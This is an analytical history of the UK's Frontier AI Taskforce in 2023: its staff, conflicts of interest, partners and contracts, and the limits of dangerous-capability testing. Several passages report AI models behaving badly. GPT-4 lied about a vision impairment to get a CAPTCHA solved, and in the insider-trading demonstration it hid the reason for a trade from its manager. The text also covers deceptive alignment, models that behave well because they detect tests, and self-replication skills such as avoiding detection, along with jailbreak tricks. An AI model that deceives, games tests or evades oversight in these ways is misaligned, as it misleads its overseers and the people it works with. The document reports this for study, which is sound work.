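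The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) called itself "a start-up inside government" in its first progress report, written by Hogarth. In practice, this meant having two leaders. Hogarth knew the technology and the people who built it, and could persuade specialists to leave universities and companies for the civil service. Ollie Ilott, the director, knew how to get things done in Whitehall. He came from Downing Street, where he had run the prime minister's domestic private office, and had earlier led the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team. Researchers worked alongside ordinary civil servants, so machine-learning experts did not have to learn how to write a business case for the Treasury.

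The progress report reads much like a start-up's update to its investors. Hogarth introduced the new recruits and partners, measured growth since his arrival eleven weeks earlier, and asked readers to apply for jobs. His main figure was the researchers' combined experience in frontier AI, which had risen from three years to more than fifty. This is a weak measure of a testing body, though an investor might well like it. Hiring one professor with twenty years' experience would add twenty years to the total, even if she had never tested a model.

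The arrangement had advantages. A call from Downing Street can settle a dispute between departments that might otherwise last for months, and the prime minister's interest probably helped with recruitment, since the Taskforce could not match private-sector salaries. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, quotes a later remark by Jack Clark of Anthropic that he would once have expected a government testing body to go badly wrong, but that the British one moved as fast as a technology start-up. Clark was well informed but hardly neutral, because his company had agreed to be tested.

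The arrangement also made the Taskforce dependent on one politician. A body that relies on the prime minister's support may lose its influence when he loses interest or leaves office. Sunak lost the general election of July 2024, but by then the Taskforce had become a permanent institute, and the new government kept it. The danger would have been more serious if the election had come a year earlier.

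Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning who had led the AI Council's work on foundation models, raised a different concern at the hearing. He told the peers that a specialist team at the centre of an organisation can take in new expertise quickly but struggles to spread it to everyone else. For example, a team in Whitehall might understand how a chatbot makes mistakes while the people who run a benefits helpline still buy a bad one. Public Health England had made a similar complaint in 2020.

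The Taskforce received little outside scrutiny in its first months. DSIT's ministers answered to Parliament for it, but much of the public information about its work came from the Taskforce itself. The government's website labelled Hogarth's account of his own team an "independent report". When peers asked him in September how he would spend the £100 million, he said it was going mainly on expert researchers, of whom he had ten so far. Baroness Harding pointed out that £100 million would pay for quite a lot of researchers. She also asked why the advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, and whether a team drawn from one discipline could design good safeguards. Harding had herself moved from business to run NHS Test and Trace, England's contact-tracing programme during the pandemic. Its reputation is much poorer than the Vaccine Taskforce's, which suggests that appointing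 an outsider with a direct line to the prime minister does not guarantee success.

Hogarth replied that the board was unfinished and already included a family doctor, and that a start-up trying to do everything at once tends to achieve nothing. Starting with a narrow focus was reasonable for a team eleven weeks old, but it gave the first specialists to arrive more say than later ones over which risks the Taskforce looked at.

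### Hogarth's investments

Hogarth had invested in several AI companies and was an early backer of Anthropic, one of the developers whose models the Taskforce planned to examine. If he had kept his shares, he might have profited from a favourable finding about Anthropic or a damaging one about a competitor, and even a fair finding would have looked suspect.

Before he started, he and Sarah Munby, DSIT's most senior civil servant, reviewed all his investments, identified those within the Taskforce's field and agreed what he would do about each. The government said in June that the measures included selling his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools to make them safer. He told the peers that this had been "reasonably expensive". The sales later cost him far more in lost gains. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900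 billion, according to a New York Times article that The Indian Express reprinted in 2026. At that valuation, a £10,000 stake from early 2023 would be worth £2.25 million, or somewhat less if diluted by new shares.

The sales dealt with the most obvious conflict but left some questions open. The published description covered companies that build foundation models, not the many start-ups that build products on top of them. The value of those start-ups, such as a firm that sells legal software based on somebody else's model, may also depend on how strictly governments regulate AI. Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, asked specifically about the business that was still investing in start-ups. Hogarth described the review of his investments but did not address that business separately.

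Stowell also urged DSIT to publish the steps it had taken. Hogarth welcomed the idea but said the companies' handling of the sales was a reason to wait until everything was complete. That suggests some sales were still unfinished in September, although the government had said in June that the safeguards would apply from the start of his role. Without publication, outsiders could not check the arrangements and had to rely on Hogarth's and Munby's good faith. There is no sign that their trust was misplaced. But a government that recruits from a small industry will often face such conflicts of interest, and the next appointee may be less willing to sell.

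### From building models to assessing their risks

The Taskforce's purpose changed mainly between late April and mid-June. In April the government talked mostly about national capability and better public services. When it announced Hogarth's appointment, it said a key focus for the coming months would be safety research ahead of the summit. It still mentioned the opportunities of AI but no longer gave a date for pilots in public services.

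In May, between the two announcements, Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 10 Downing Street. He told the New York Times in 2026 that they had warned him AI was advancing ever faster and would have far-reaching effects on national security, employment and the work of government. He recalled that the speed had surprised even them. Ritchie and his co-authors add that the three men discussed the risk of human extinction and argued that Britain could lead an international summit.

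The Taskforce already had its name and its £100 million before this meeting, so the newspaper's account, which traces the British institute's origins to the meeting, is too simple. The meeting may well have changed what Sunak wanted from the Taskforce, but he was recalling it three years later, as the founder of an institute that had since done well. He had also heard similar warnings elsewhere. In March an open letter had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and at the end of May the heads of the same three companies signed a public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

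The choice of Hogarth as chair is firmer evidence of a change of mind. According to Ritchie and colleagues, he had signed the March letter and written an essay against the race to build artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could match people at most intellectual tasks. The essay also proposed an international laboratory. Sunak probably wouldn't have picked him if he had mainly wanted a British competitor to ChatGPT. The summit, which Sunak announced that same month, gave the Taskforce a deadline. Hogarth told the peers in September that the summit was seven weeks away and that his team had to be ready to deliver on the prime minister's instructions.

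Cost may also have mattered, though ministers did not give it as a reason. Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Stability AI, a London company that publishes its models for others to use, told the same hearing that GPT-4 had cost about $100 million to train and develop. One such model would have used up most of the Taskforce's budget and would probably have been out of date within a year or two. The same money could pay for many researchers to test other people's models.

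On 7 September, the Foundation Model Taskforce was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. Hogarth linked the new name to the risk that more capable systems would make cyberattacks and biological attacks easier, and argued that a neutral body had to do the testing because companies should not be "marking their own homework". The new name referred to the handful of most powerful models, nearly all of them American, whereas the old one had covered any foundation model, including a small one that a British company might build for hospitals.

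Twelve days later, ministers wrote in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) that the Taskforce would still pursue its original aims of strengthening British AI and finding uses for frontier models in the public sector. When Harding asked Hogarth whether he had given up on opportunities in favour of risks, Hogarth said no and described the matter as "a sequencing challenge", with national security first. Brooks welcomed the Taskforce but thought the government was neglecting everyone who worked on smaller and more open models. He pointed out that France had put €40 million into open-source development while the Taskforce was getting started. His company stood to gain from such spending, but he was asking for much the same help for British AI developers that ministers had promised in April.

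## What did the Taskforce achieve before the summit?

When the summit opened on 1 November 2023, the Taskforce had a small team of researchers, eleven outside partners and four short demonstrations of AI risk. It had not published a test of any model, and was still working to secure the model access that three companies had promised in June. Ian Hogarth had chaired it for about nineteen weeks, and most of the public record of that time comes from his two progress reports, dated 7 September and 30 October.

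### The researchers

When Hogarth arrived, DSIT had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had put his PhD on hold in April to join the department. By September the team included people from DeepMind, Microsoft and several AI safety organisations, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce's first report. Yarin Gal, who led a machine-learning group at Oxford, became research director but kept his post there. David Krueger of Cambridge helped to plan the research. Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* described his role as consultative.

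By 12 September, when he appeared before the House of Lords, Hogarth had ten researchers, up from one eleven weeks earlier. He told the peers that the people he wanted could earn ten times as much by staying in the private sector, according to the transcript in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023). The growth was fast for a government team paying civil service salaries.

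Hogarth's preferred measure, the team's combined experience in frontier AI, rose from 50 years in early September to 150 by 30 October. Ten people with 50 years between them average five years each, so 150 years at that average would mean about thirty people. Hogarth gave no headcount in October, but the AI Security Institute (the British institute's present name) reports on its website that 23 new researchers joined between October 2023 and early February 2024, and that the technical team had just over 30 researchers that May. Unless many people had left in the meantime, the October team probably had between ten and fifteen. Hogarth wrote that he had "tripled the capacity" of the team, but he had probably hired a few people with long careers or counted more part-timers, so the team could not necessarily run three times as many tests.

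The starting figure is also debatable, because it counted only people whom the department employed. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor who had served on the AI Council, told the peers that he felt "a little annoyed" to hear that government lacked expertise, since he had been advising it for seven years. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, was already working with the security services. Hogarth's figure is a fair count of the people in Whitehall who could have tested a model that week, but it understates the expertise the state could have called on.

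In its October report, the Taskforce announced two well-known recruits. Jade Leung had led OpenAI's work on governing advanced AI. Rumman Chowdhury, who had helped run a large public red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacking conference that summer, joined to work on AI's effects on society. The Taskforce was still advertising for engineers that week. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* described two vacancies, one for a software engineer to build tools when the team could not buy suitable ones.

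### The advisory board and the House of Lords

Hogarth named seven advisers in September. Two were AI researchers: Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, and Paul Christiano, who later joined the US institute. Three worked in national security: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. The others were Matt Clifford, who served as vice-chair, and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges.

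The mix brought together people who could test a model and people who knew what an attacker would need. Hogarth complained that companies had been left to work out the security implications of their own software, with no connection to government experts.

At the hearing, Baroness Harding objected that the board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. She drew on the example of in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which Hogarth had just used for a different purpose. The first IVF baby was born in 1978, and Parliament passed a law on the technique in 1990, after an inquiry chaired by Mary Warnock. Hogarth thought Britain had handled the technology well because its public institutions employed people who understood it. Harding pointed out that Warnock was a philosopher, not a biologist. Both were right about the history, but Harding's point was harder for the Taskforce to absorb, because even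 after scientists had told the inquiry how an embryo develops, somebody had to decide what people should be allowed to do with one.

Hogarth asked for patience and argued that security risks reach ordinary people. His example was WannaCry, the 2017 ransomware attack, which disrupted more than 80 NHS trusts and by his figures did £90 million of damage. That is a good reason to study cyberattacks early, but it doesn't explain why an ethicist would have to wait. By the end of October he had added Chowdhury to the staff, but his second report announced no new board members.

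Lawrence asked why, if security was the priority, the Taskforce was not in the Ministry of Defence. A recent American task force on similar technology was purely military. Baroness Stowell, the committee's chair, asked what the public would get for its money. Hogarth said he would feel he had done a good job if the average British person felt safer and saw some benefit in daily life. Making people feel safer is an odd target for a testing body, since honest testing may well find things that make them feel less safe.

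One adviser, Christiano, had co-founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, was the first partner organisation on Hogarth's list. IBTimes UK's *Britain's AI task force aims to tackle cybersecurity threats* reported that advisers joined in an individual capacity. It also mentioned a restriction on procurement deals, but the wording is too garbled to show how the restriction worked.

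### What the partners were asked to study

The Taskforce could not hire specialists in every risk by November, so it brought them in from other organisations. One of these, ARC Evals, now an independent organisation called METR, worked on autonomy. It had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release, looking for what it called "autonomous replication and adaptation". A model with this ability might rent a server, copy itself there, earn money to pay the bill, and find another provider when the first one shut it down. Hogarth wanted ARC Evals to look at risks "just beyond the frontier", those that slightly better models might bring.

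Trail of Bits, a security firm, worked on the risk of cyberattacks for the Taskforce. Heidy Khlaaf, who had led the safety evaluation of OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, led the firm's work. The contract notice, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023), specified "structured foundation evaluations around cyber capabilities". Ministers had renamed the Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce eleven days before they signed the contract, but the notice still described its purpose as the safe use of foundation models across the economy.

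Three more partners followed in October, according to a government notice reproduced in *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (Dean, 2023). Gryphon Scientific, an American consultancy with experience in biodefence, would examine whether language models could drive rapid progress in the life sciences. The question covers both vaccines and weapons, because a model that helps a student fix a failed experiment may also help someone trying to make a weapon. RAND, an American research institute, probably worked on biology too. Hogarth named it in September without giving its topic, but one of the two researchers he mentioned, Christopher Mouton, was then studying whether language models could help plan a biological attack.

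Faculty, a British AI company, studied how much a model could help a beginner with bad intentions, which researchers call "uplift". If a novice with a search engine can complete two of the ten steps in a cyberattack, and a similar novice who also has a chatbot can complete five, the chatbot's uplift is three steps. The comparison matters because a chatbot's frightening answer adds no uplift if the same answer is on the first page of a web search. Faculty also had to estimate how future models might increase the risk, which is much harder to test. Advai, another British company, searched for weaknesses in the models, such as ways to get past their safeguards.

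Apollo Research worked on deception and loss of control. It was particularly interested in "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves as its developers want during training and testing while pursuing a different aim. This would make any testing body's results less reliable, because such a model might pass the tests by detecting that it was being tested.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, lent its two founders, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, to develop evaluations of social effects. OpenMined, which builds software for managing access to data and models, was to help researchers in different governments and organisations work together. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the May statement on extinction, connected the Taskforce to other scientists. Hogarth did not specify a role for Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, and wrote only that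 the Taskforce would be "engaging with" its team.

"Partner" covered anything from a paid contractor to a useful contact. The institute's website now lists four partnerships in the first report and six more in the second, for a total of ten, while Hogarth claimed eleven.

### What the contracts show

| Partner | Value | Contract period in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty | £487,325 | 5 September to 3 November |
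| Trail of Bits | £406,100 | 18 September to 30 October |
| Advai | £122,870 | 25 September to 20 November |
| Gryphon Scientific | £52,776 | 21 September to 20 November |

These four contracts total about £1.07 million, or roughly 1% of the Taskforce's £100 million. Contracts Finder (2023), the government's register of public contracts, lists an earlier Taskforce contract for £164,700, which began on 24 July. The register also lists an £88,000 contract covering the two weeks before the Trail of Bits contract. The two share a tender number, so the £88,000 probably paid for an earlier stage of the same work.

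None of the four partners faced a normal competition. Faculty received a direct award for "a unique capability", according to its Contracts Finder entry, and the reason listed for Advai is nearly the same. The department wrote that, for technical reasons, only Trail of Bits could do the cyber work. The department received one tender for that work and gave price as the criterion for choosing it. A full competition might have taken longer than the contracts, so the shortcut is understandable. But many firms test computer security, and the notices contain no explanation of what made these suppliers unique.

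The contract dates also limit what the research could have contributed to the summit. The government said in October that findings from the three newest partners would feed into presentations and discussions there. Contracts Finder shows that Gryphon's contract ran until nearly three weeks after the summit, as did Advai's. Both could have supplied early results, but probably not finished studies. In January 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave Gryphon a second contract, worth £267,618, according to the department's *Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI's AI Safety Programmes* (2024). The first contract was worth a fifth as much and looks like a pilot.

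### The promise of access

In June, Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models. Early access suggests that testers see a model before the public does, but priority access could mean a place at the front of the queue for a product already on sale. A company could provide that without ever showing the government an unreleased model. The phrase also did not specify which models were covered, how long testers would have, or what a company would do if they found something alarming.

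The government's language soon became more ambitious. In September Hogarth wrote that the companies had "already committed to giving us deep model access". In a press release the same day, reprinted by Security on Screen, the government promised "deep access" so that researchers would have all the tools they needed. By 30 October it was using the phrase "early and deeper access".

None of these phrases specified how much access the companies would give, and Hogarth's plans needed much more than an ordinary account. His researchers hoped to fine-tune models by training them further on chosen examples, which brings a test closer to what a determined attacker could do with a stolen copy. Hogarth told the peers that assessing cyber risks required this kind of expertise. He also planned interpretability research, which studies the calculations inside a model and usually needs access to its weights,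 which companies guard closely. The published promise did not say that any of the three companies would allow fine-tuning or share its weights.

The Frontier AI Taskforce's second report was careful in describing what had happened since June. Hogarth wrote that his team had been working with the companies "to secure this world first model access". He didn't say that the work was complete or name a model his researchers had been given access to. They may have had some access by then, but Hogarth was keen to report progress and would surely have announced a finished agreement. "World first" is generous unless it refers only to governments, since ARC Evals had tested unreleased models from two of the three companies before the Taskforce existed. The institute's own chronology places the start of its pre-deployment testing after the October report.

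Researchers also needed computing power, particularly to study the insides of large models. The data science team in Downing Street helped with this from the start. Isambard-AI, a supercomputer planned for the University of Bristol with thousands of specialised chips, would provide more, but it had not been built by October 2023. The Frontier AI Taskforce listed its support for the machine among its achievements, and the institute now credits the Taskforce on its website with helping to "establish the UK's fastest supercomputer".

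### The demonstrations at Bletchley Park

The most visible product of the nineteen weeks was a set of ten-minute demonstrations for the first day of the summit. They covered misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Hogarth expected them to be "the most compelling and nuanced presentations" of frontier AI risk that any government had given, though few governments had given any.

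The best-known demonstration, from Apollo Research, concerned loss of control. GPT-4, playing a trader at an imaginary firm, traded on an inside tip and then hid the reason from its manager. The Taskforce's reports give only the subjects of the demonstrations, so the content of the others is less clear. The partners' tasks suggest that the misuse demonstration drew on the work on cyberattacks and novices, and that the societal harm demonstration drew on the Collective Intelligence Project's work.

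To explain why AI progress is hard to predict, Hogarth told the Lords that people are bad at imagining exponential growth and so tend to underestimate what is coming. He said that the computing power used for a single model had grown by a factor of 100 million in ten years, which is equivalent to doubling about every four and a half months. He thought growth might slow down, but that another factor of a million was possible over the next decade, which would still mean doubling about every six months. In his second report, he wrote that a handful of companies would probably finish training much more capable models in the first half of 2024.

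A ten-minute demonstration can show a minister that a model can do something, but not how often it does so, or whether small changes to the set-up would produce a different result. Hogarth also hoped the demonstrations would raise awareness of the risks and of "the need for coordinated action". That was a reasonable aim for the host of a summit, but it was in tension with the Taskforce's claim to be a neutral examiner, because someone who wants to persuade will naturally pick the most striking case. The UK government wrote afterwards that the Taskforce had received "two days of praise" for its work, but praise from guests at the government's own event is weak evidence of quality.

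Outsiders had little else to judge the research by. Hogarth pointed to hundreds of conference papers by his researchers and partners and linked to three recent ones. One was about algorithms that help AI systems search and improve, another was about a failure of language models to generalise what they have learned, and the third was about letting the public help write a chatbot's principles. They show that the Taskforce had attracted productive people, but none reported a government test of whether a model was dangerous.

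In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, Donelan (2023) told Stowell on 2 November that the new institute would provide technical tools for governance and regulation. Her "possible examples" included secure ways to fine-tune models on sensitive data and methods of checking training data for bias. The institute published its first technical results in May 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. They came from tests in April of models that were already public.

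## Could the testing methods of 2023 support a government institute?

In 2023 testers could sometimes show that an AI model had a dangerous ability, but they had no reliable way to show that it lacked one. An institute that used their methods could give ministers useful warnings but would have much less basis for reassuring them. Several of the testers said so at the time.

### How a dangerous-capability evaluation worked

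*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) set out the theory in May 2023, the month after ministers funded the Taskforce. It proposed that developers test whether a model was able to cause extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and whether it was inclined to. Its 21 authors included Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark. They also included Yoshua Bengio, Paul Christiano, Jade Leung and Divya Siddarth, who all later advised, joined or assisted the Taskforce.

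Shevlane and colleagues expected a model's inclinations to be harder to test than its abilities. A chatbot may say that it doesn't object to being shut down, for example, but this reveals little about what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent it. The main experiments of 2023 therefore dealt with abilities. Shevlane and colleagues suggested interpreting the results cautiously, by treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, on the assumption that somebody will misuse it or that it will pursue the wrong aims.

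Testers first have to describe the threat they are testing for. If a government wants to know whether a new model would help a criminal gang disable a hospital's computers and demand a ransom, its testers have to decide what the gang already knows and how it would get in. If they imagine an attack through the hospital's website, they may miss a gang that uses the model to write convincing fake emails from the finance director. Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous abilities, including cyberattack, deception and building new AI systems, but accepted that nobody could foresee every route to disaster. They also thought the worst cases would combine several abilities, so testing each ability separately could miss them.

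The testers then turn the threat into tasks that a model can attempt safely. They might ask it to find a flaw in a copy of the hospital's booking software, write a program that exploits the flaw, and move from one machine to another. Each task represents only part of a real attack, in which somebody might notice the intruder and disconnect the machine. If the tasks are all very easy or very hard, every model gets the same score and the testers can't tell whether models are becoming more capable.

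The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model's best performance out of it. Testers try different instructions, give the model tools such as a web browser, and sometimes fine-tune it for the task. They can easily stop too early. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could greatly improve its answers, so anyone who tested it before then would have underestimated it. A model that has the skill may also score zero because it refuses the task. And a model that can distinguish a test from real use might behave well only during the test.

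Scoring is simple when testers can hide a password on the target machine and check whether the model finds it. Scoring an attack plan requires expert judges, who may disagree. Results also vary by chance, so the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

Finally, the testers have to say what the score means for the hospital. That depends on things no model test measures, such as whether the hospital keeps good backups or whether the gang can combine the model with another tool released next year. Shevlane and colleagues called evaluation necessary but not sufficient, and warned that too much faith in good results could lead developers to release risky models under "a false sense of security".

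### The tests of autonomy

ARC Evals, now METR, had looked for signs of autonomous replication in GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release. In one test, the researchers used GPT-4 to write messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs. They wanted the worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment.

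The episode became famous and showed that GPT-4 could produce a plausible lie when one was useful. On the larger question of whether the model could replicate on its own, OpenAI reported that it had been ineffective. But ARC Evals had not fine-tuned the model for the tasks, and it had tested an earlier, somewhat different version from the one OpenAI released.

ARC Evals then published a fuller set of tests in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). The researchers built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running commands on a computer. The researchers gave each agent twelve tasks. An easy one was to search a computer's files for a password, and a much harder one was to carry out a phishing attack on a particular person. When a model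 refused to continue, the researchers overrode the refusal because they were testing its ability, not its willingness.

The agents completed 9 of the 48 runs, and the best agent managed 4 of the 12 tasks. Kinniment and colleagues at ARC Evals concluded that casual users who couldn't fine-tune these models were very unlikely to get anywhere near autonomous replication with them, but were much less confident about anything beyond that. They saw many ways to improve their agents, and thought that fine-tuning by the developers might make the models considerably better at such tasks, even if it was done for another purpose. They therefore said that their results set no upper bound on the risk.

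The caution was justified, because each agent had only one recorded run at each task. An agent with a 20% chance of completing a task will usually fail a single attempt. The 39 failures show that these agents were unreliable, which is useful to know about an assistant but less reassuring about an attacker, who can try again.

### RAND's trial of attack planning

RAND set out to measure uplift by comparing people who had a chatbot with people who did not. In October 2023, shortly before the summit, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2023) reported preliminary findings in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. They reported that language models could generate worrying text about biological weapons, but left the practical effect of that text to later research. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) published the results of the comparison in the final report in January 2024.

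The researchers wrote four scenarios, each with a different kind of attacker, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. For each scenario, three teams of three people had to plan a biological attack. One team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two chatbots, which the report calls LLM A and LLM B. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They discussed each plan before settling on final scores.

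RAND combined the scores for biology and operations by taking their geometric mean, which is the square root of the two multiplied together. This penalises a plan that is strong in one area and very weak in the other. One team scored 4.50 for operations but 1.25 for biology, so its combined score was 2.37, compared with 2.88 for an ordinary average.

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
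|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The teams with a chatbot scored 0.22 points lower on average than those without one. The p-value was 0.64, which means that if chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. None of the plans was good enough to carry out. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of summer 2023 could not usefully help plan a biological attack.

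The comparison was also a useful check on the teams' own impressions. The LLM B team in the first scenario was pleased with the information it got from the model, but its plan received the lowest score of the twelve.

### What a result of "no difference" can show

The trial had only four teams without a chatbot and eight with one, and their scores varied a great deal. The standard error of the difference, which measures how far chance is likely to move it, works out to about 0.46 points from RAND's published figures. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from roughly -1.25 to 0.80 points, so the results are compatible with chatbots making the plans anywhere from a good deal worse to 0.80 points better. The trial could have missed an improvement large enough to raise the average internet-only plan from 3.52 to 4.32, the score of the best internet-only team.

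With this much variation, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit of about 1.4 points. To have the same chance of detecting a benefit of half a point, RAND would have needed about 50 teams with a chatbot and 50 without, or 300 people. The trial is fair evidence against a very large effect from these two chatbots, but it can't show that the effect was zero.

Averages can also hide the cases that matter most. Suppose a chatbot makes no difference to nineteen teams in twenty but turns the twentieth into a serious threat. A trial with eight chatbot teams would have about a two-in-three chance (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66) of including no such team and so finding no effect.

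Mouton and colleagues cautioned that their volunteers may have lacked the knowledge to imitate real attackers, and that the design of the exercise may have kept the teams from producing a workable plan. LLM A also refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to searching the web. The trial therefore measured the chatbot's safeguards along with its knowledge, and someone who got past the safeguards might have received more help.

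RAND also ran three extra teams with different backgrounds. Two had little experience of biology or language models, and produced the worst and third-worst of all fifteen plans despite having a chatbot. The third, whose members were skilled at getting round a chatbot's safeguards, scored highest, at 5.24. RAND attributed this mainly to the team's diligent reading of scientific papers and not to the model. Who was on a team seems to have mattered more than whether it had a chatbot, though the comparison is a little unfair to the other teams because only four experts scored the top plan and it skipped the group discussion, which had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.

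The experiment was also narrower than RAND's presentation of it. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought it might be an overstatement to conclude that language models did not increase the risk of an attack, because the study had examined only planning. A chatbot that was little use for writing a plan might still help someone whose laboratory experiment had failed. Conversely, practical work may be so difficult that better plans make little difference. RAND noted that biological weapons figured in only 36 of the 209,706 terrorist attacks recorded in a database covering 50 years.

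### The sceptics

Some of the strongest criticism came from Anthropic, one of the three companies that had promised Britain access to their models. Its *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) appeared on 4 October, four weeks before the summit. The paper's examples start with the easiest kind of test, a multiple-choice exam for language models called MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. Anthropic found that relabelling the answers from (A) to (1), or adding a space, could change a model's score by about 5%. Some questions had wrong answers marked as correct, and because the exam was so widely used, its questions were likely to have been in models' training data.

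Another of its examples was a bias test on which 0 means no bias and 1 means strong stereotyping. The company was pleased when some of its models scored 0. Then one of the test's developers, who worked at Anthropic, asked whether the models were answering the questions at all, and it turned out they weren't. A safety test can go wrong in the same way if a model is too confused or too reluctant to attempt the task.

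Anthropic also described being tested by ARC Evals. The work needed full-time support from Anthropic's own staff. ARC Evals withheld some details of its methods from the company to protect the integrity of the test, and after reading the final report Anthropic realised that it could have helped the testers find more worrying behaviour. If outside testers explain their methods, the developer can help them find more of what the model can do, but it can also prepare the model for the test. Anthropic had an obvious interest in recommending closer cooperation, but its admission is fairly credible because a company hoping to reassure the public gains little by saying that outsiders had missed things.

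Secrecy causes a related problem for government testers who rely on classified knowledge. Anthropic pointed out that people with security clearances may not be free to tell a developer everything they find, which makes faults harder to fix. The company raised these difficulties again in *Red teaming and model evaluations*, part of its policy response to the British government, which intended to test the company's models.

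Apollo Research, which had built the insider-trading demonstration for the summit, made a broader complaint in January 2024. Its *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024) called evaluation "much more an art than a science". It cited research in which small changes to the format of a question moved the accuracy of some openly available models by up to 76 percentage points. It also described how the ranking of Google's Gemini Ultra and OpenAI's GPT-4 on the MMLU exam had depended on the method used. Gemini Ultra came out ahead when Google used a new way of combining several answers, but GPT-4 was ahead when both models gave 32 answers to each question and the most common one counted. Days later, Microsoft researchers used another prompting method to set a new record, narrowly above Gemini Ultra's. When results depend this much on the method, evaluators will struggle to show that a model that fails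 a dangerous task would also fail it under a different method.

Apollo Research wanted testers to eventually be able to say, for example, that a bad outcome had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening under normal use. To support that claim with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 30,000 independent trials that resembled normal use, with no bad outcomes, whereas RAND's exercise had taken seven weeks to produce fifteen plans.

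Apollo compared AI testing with aviation, where early pilots were mainly trying to stay in the air and detailed safety rules backed by statistics came only after about 1960. The comparison may be too hopeful, because engineers can bend a wing until it breaks and expect the next wing of the same design to behave similarly, whereas AI developers replace their models every few months. Unlike an aeroplane, an AI model can also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo evaluates models, so it stood to gain from the research funding it asked for, though much of its evidence came from other people's papers.

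The critics wanted different remedies. Anthropic and Apollo wanted standard tests that others could repeat. Mouton and colleagues warned that too much standardisation would protect people against a short list of expected attacks but not against the others that inventive attackers come up with. A government institute would need both standard tests and more flexible ones, which require different staff.

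### The institute's answer

The UK government accepted much of this criticism in the institute's founding paper. It declined to certify systems as safe and described evaluations as an early warning system for some of the most worrying risks. The institute would also work to improve the methods, by studying what claims an evaluation can support and addressing what the paper called the "evaluation-capability gap", where testers underestimate what a system can do. It would do other safety research too, because evaluations might have fundamental limits in what they could reveal.

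This was a sound answer to people who said the science was immature. If a government had waited for the science to mature, it would have had no staff able to contribute to it, and companies would have kept running nearly all the tests themselves. The UK government noted that outsiders could not verify those results.

The answer was less convincing about how people would use the findings. A minister who hears that the institute has tested a model and found nothing alarming may reasonably take it as good news, whatever the founding paper said about certificates. The company can also advertise that the government has tested its model. Refusing to use the word "safe" only partly prevents this kind of overtrust, which Shevlane and colleagues had warned about six months earlier.

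### Finding dangerous abilities

Testing worked best for discovering what models could do. The British institute reported in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release. That May it published results for five unnamed models. Several answered questions in chemistry and biology about as well as people with PhD-level training. They could solve simple hacking problems meant for secondary school students but struggled with university-level ones. All five gave harmful answers when testers used basic tricks to get round their safeguards.

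The finding about safeguards was the most useful of these because it needed the least interpretation. A biology exam doesn't show whether a model can apply the knowledge being tested. But if a simple trick makes a model give a harmful answer it was supposed to refuse, the safeguard has failed, and the developer can try to repair it.

In 2025 the institute returned to the question that ARC Evals had asked about autonomy. Its RepliBench test divides self-replication into smaller skills, such as passing identity checks, obtaining computing power and avoiding detection. *RepliBench*, a page on the test-tracking website TakeOverBench, lists 86 tasks in 20 groups and a score of 68% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. That score is not directly comparable with the 9 successes in 48 runs of 2023, because the tasks are different. A model can also do well on most of the separate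 skills and still fail to combine them.

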